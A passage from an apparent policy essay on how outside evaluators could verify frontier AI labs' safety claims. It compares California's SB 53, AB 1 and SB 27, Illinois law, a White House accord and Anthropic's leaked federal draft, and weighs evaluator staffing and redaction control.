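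6 × 3 × 27.5 = 495 person-weeks

That is about eleven specialists working 45 weeks a year, which seems feasible. Funding is available too, since METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Finding and keeping the eleven specialists would be harder, because the labs want to hire the same people. The number needed would rise quickly if reviewers had to check every promise in a policy, or if the law covered many more companies.

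### What lawmakers and experts propose

In *Trust but Verify*, their November report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues focus on verification. They think California will have to improve its ability to evaluate AI, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They present SB 53 as a first step, which is fair, because so far the law relies much more on trusting developers than on checking their claims.

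Job moves by people who worked on the report also show how small this field is. Tino Cuéllar, one of its writers, has since moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of its advisers, to OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, went to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports and risk summaries. These moves don't discredit the report, and the state badly needs people who can understand what the labs send it. But with so few experts, it will be hard to staff the labs, the regulators and the auditors at once.

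In Congress, the dispute is between the Frontier Act and a draft that Anthropic circulated privately until Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web reported that month that Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to have a license, and would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the bill already before Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would remove.

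Encode's Nathan Calvin argued that the draft would make it extremely hard for the executive branch to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company could have handled some of the matters Calvin listed better, but he defended its record and wrote that it had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one California passed. Anthropic also promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". The high bar for blocking a model is a more important flaw for outside review than that wording. Even if an evaluator found a model dangerous and officials agreed, the company could release it unless the officials could prove in court that the danger was imminent.

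California's Assembly Bill 1, introduced on 7 December, would require evaluators inside the companies. Mowshowitz describes it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators, "actual enforcement" and a lower compute threshold of 10^25 operations. It would also count AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. This goes well beyond the monitoring duties that OpenAI proposed in August. Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author, and the state's Department of Justice is a co-sponsor.

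| | Outside check | Legal force | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Yearly independent audit of compliance | Binding | Audits start in 2028 |
| White House accord | Outside auditors or evaluators | Voluntary | Auditors due by 31 December |
| Anthropic's federal draft | Evaluators, with no license needed | Would bind, and override some state laws | Leaked; Anthropic promised revisions |
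| California AB 1 | Evaluators embedded in companies | Would bind, with stronger enforcement than SB 53 | Introduced on 7 December |

A companion bill from State Senator Josh Becker, SB 27, would go further than any of these. It would limit the share of computing power that companies use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for AI research. Such a law would need outside checks, because a limit on research computing means little if only the company knows how it uses its computers. Anthropic withdrew this same division of computing power from METR's assessment. Mowshowitz supports both bills, and several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves, have praised one or both.

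AB 1 comes closest to giving an outsider the access METR had, without needing a company's invitation. Its value to the public will depend heavily on who controls the redactions. If companies can remove whatever might help a competitor, Californians could get just a verdict and a list of what was missing, as METR's readers did in November. The legislature could instead have the evaluators send an unredacted report to a few officials able to judge it, and require the company to justify each redaction to them. The officials would then have to protect the report as well as the labs do.

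The lower threshold would also strain the supply of evaluators, because far more models exceed 10^25 operations than 10^26. If AB 1 required embedded evaluators at every developer above it, smaller companies would compete with OpenAI and Anthropic for the same few specialists. California could start with the companies that do the most AI research with their own models, where METR found the largest gap between what the public knew and what the company did.
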